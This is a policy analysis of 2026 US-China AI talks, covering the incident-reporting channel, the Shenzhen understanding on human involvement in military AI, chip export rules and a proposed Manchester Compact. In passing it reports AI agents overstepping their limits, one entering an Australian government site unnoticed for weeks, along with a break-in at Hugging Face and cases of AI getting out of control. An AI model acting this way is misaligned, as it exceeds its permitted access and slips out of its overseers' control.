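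"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for systems that outperform people at everything. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statements kept using "AI." The difference may be only stylistic, but a channel for "SI incidents" could turn out to cover different events from a channel for "AI-related incidents."

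The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If AI misled a commander at sea, the other country's navy might need the military channel sooner than the AI channel.

### Thresholds, staff and duties

It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, without naming it. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).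 A week later the governments still had not announced a date. Reuters' report of Bessent's 20 November account of the summit includes an understanding on military AI but no dialogue session. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides in the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary listed none of these topics.

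As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side had to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this in private.

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July 2026. If the two governments had reported every case, they would have sent about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon have stopped reading them. If they had reported only cases that harmed the other country, Washington would have reported none of that summer's best-known incidents, because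 none hit a Chinese target.

Wang thinks the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. If each country decides for itself, it can keep an embarrassing incident quiet. If the country receiving the alerts decides, it can demand an explanation whenever a rival's model misbehaves, and learn something about the model each time. Wang expects Beijing to insist on equal terms so that Washington can't define a serious threat alone.

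A strict duty to report would also depend on how quickly companies discover incidents. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government site. If the site had been Chinese and the United States had promised to warn Beijing within an hour, the hour would have started only when someone in Washington found out. American officials would then have had to persuade Beijing that the eight-week delay had been an oversight.

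### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day they issued the nuclear declaration with Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of the agreement: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

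The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would leave small operations to machines. Neither defines involvement, so a commander who approves forty targets in a minute would count as involved, as would one who spends an hour questioning an AI's plan.

A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how little the understanding might prevent. American forces almost boarded a merchant ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. Wang adds that the ship was Chinese, that the chatbot's report described nuclear weapons parts on their way to Iran, and that aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. People were involved at every stage, so boarding the ship would have kept the Shenzhen promise and still caused a confrontation with China.

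Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. The licensing rule for these data centres took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them.

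*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely. If so, the chip rule would slow a leading Chinese company much more than anything the two presidents agreed to. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the lead had nothing to do with keeping people in charge of military operations.

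### Whether the incidents caused the agreements

The agreements of September and November came soon after a run of AI incidents, but the order of events makes a connection between them less certain. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) looked ahead to the Washington summit on 14 September and credited fears of a catastrophe with putting AI at the top of the agenda.

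| Meeting with Xi | Recent AI shock that the public knew about | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | ChatGPT and the warnings that followed | Agreement to hold talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | None comparable | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| Busan, October 2025 | None comparable | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, announced in April | Agreement to hold new talks |
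| Washington, September 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face; the report of the near-boarding | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Anthropic's disclosures in October | Human involvement in military decisions |

All three meetings in 2026 followed a shock, but this is weak evidence of a causal link because alarming AI news had become so frequent by then that almost any meeting would have followed some. Similarly, almost any date in the Cold War came within five years of a treaty. The meeting in Lima produced a commitment without a shock, so a shock was not necessary. Every commitment between the two countries came at a meeting of their presidents, and the dates of those meetings depended on state visits and regular international summits.

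Trump and Xi agreed to the new talks in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The idea of the channel was older still. By August 2025, Lawfare had published a proposal for an AI hotline covering both civilian and military systems, and suggested that the two governments could simply agree to discuss AI incidents over their existing lines.

Much of what happened that summer came to light too late to have prompted the American proposal of 20 September. Australia's prime minister announced the intrusion into the Medicare statistics site four days after the proposal, and Anthropic found the false murder tip eight days after it. Of the main incidents, only the break-in at Hugging Face had been public for long by then.

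The near-boarding is a better candidate, because it involved a Chinese ship and could have led to violence. Wang points out that CNN revealed it on 18 September, two days before the talks, and suggests that it explains why AI got its own channel, though he notes that neither government has linked the two. Reuters had reported the planned talks two weeks before CNN's story, so the story can't have started them. It may have made a channel for incidents look more urgent, or American officials who had known about the error since the spring may already have wanted one, though nothing public shows that they did. When asked about the ship, China's foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

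Some of the presidents' reasons for agreeing had little to do with AI. The truce in their trade war was due to expire in November, and in September they extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the extension put off the main questions about tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. An AI channel gave the leaders something new to announce without requiring either to make concessions on tariffs or chips.

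For Beijing, the dialogue also helped to show that the two countries deal with each other as equals. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that talks with Washington on AI were part of building a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", Xinhua reported. China had pursued that kind of relationship since at least the May summit, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), so it would have had a reason to hold the talks even if no AI had misbehaved.

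These motives do not fully explain the choice of AI, because presidents who only wanted an easy result had other options. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. Someone in each government evidently wanted AI on the list, and concern about accidents is a reasonable guess at the reason.

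A stricter test is whether either government accepted something after the incidents that it had refused before, and there is little sign that either did. Both had agreed in May to discuss AI safety, and incident reporting was an obvious topic. Neither accepted anything more demanding. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and despite appeals from the companies themselves. Even when he approved the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

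The incidents may therefore have affected the agenda and the wording, but the evidence that they caused the agreements is weak. There is stronger evidence that the missile crisis led to the 1963 test ban, because Khrushchev had rejected the ban before the crisis and accepted it afterward.

### Confidence-building, arms control and the comparison with 1963

In an analysis published on 6 November, Erica Lonergan concludes that the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement should be judged as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they limit neither country and have no means of enforcement. By that standard, they succeed if they make each government's actions clearer to the other and so reduce the risk that an accident escalates.

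She thinks both countries face the same trade-off. They want the military advantages of AI, which can analyse intelligence, recommend targets and help direct forces, but they fear its effect on a crisis between two nuclear powers. China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation in an official 2021 paper on military AI. The two countries' fears overlap only partly, because China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's security. A confidence-building measure suits such governments because it reduces one danger and lets them keep competing.

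The agreement's small scale is not in itself a sign of failure. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, notes that Cold War confidence-building also began with small steps, such as the hotline, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Such measures let a government lower tensions while still guarding against a rival that may be hostile.

The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after Lonergan wrote, fits her description less well. A rule that AI may not start a major operation on its own would limit how armed forces use a weapon, which is a form of arms control. But whether a promise requires anyone to give something up matters more than its subject. American policy already requires commanders to exercise human judgement over the use of force, and neither country has said it will change a weapon or a plan.

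| | Hotline, 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the event usually credited | Almost 8 months | 9 months | Under 11 weeks | About 4 months |
| Form | Signed memorandum with technical annex | Signed treaty | A sentence in each government's statement | Bessent's description |
| Duties | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly | Stop three kinds of nuclear explosion | Unspecified in public as of 17 November | Involve a person in major operations |
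| How a rival would notice a breach | Messages would not arrive | Debris and signals from the explosion | Often it would not | It could not tell from outside |

The AI agreements seem to have been reached faster than those of 1963, counting from the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but the governments of 1963 spent much of their time working out details that the AI agreements have so far left open. The hotline was working 71 days after they signed the memorandum. Fifty-three days after the Washington announcement, the public still did not know who would answer the AI channel.

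The AI channel also needs more rules than the hotline did. Leaders could send whatever they chose over the hotline, so nobody had to define an emergency. A system for reporting AI incidents is closer to the 1971 accidents agreement, but few events counted as an unexplained nuclear incident, and both sides would have recognised one. Christopher LaRoche, a scholar quoted by EconoTimes, warns that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for AI incidents and a common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

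If no alert comes over the AI channel for a year, there may have been no serious incidents, or one side may have hidden them. An American president could check the test ban by sampling the air, but neither government has a comparable way to check whether the other is reporting AI incidents honestly. A company's disclosures or a leak would sometimes reveal an incident that a government had not reported.

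The channel depends on the wider relationship more than the hotline did. The US Treasury has led the American side of the talks, and the first session was part of trade negotiations. This arrangement gives the dialogue a regular forum and senior officials, which the Geneva talks lacked, but a new trade war could end it. The superpowers negotiated the hotline at a disarmament conference and kept it working through later confrontations, including several in which they backed opposite sides.

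### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, calling on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

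The compact would go further than the Bletchley Declaration if governments accepted the independent checks. It would also bring in countries outside the US–China channel, such as Australia, a G20 member that suffered one of the most serious intrusions of 2026.

Washington and Beijing have both said they support human control, so they could probably sign that part of the text. Independent checks will be much harder, because the G20 works by consensus and either country could block them. China may also object to the forum, since Guo said on 28 September that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.
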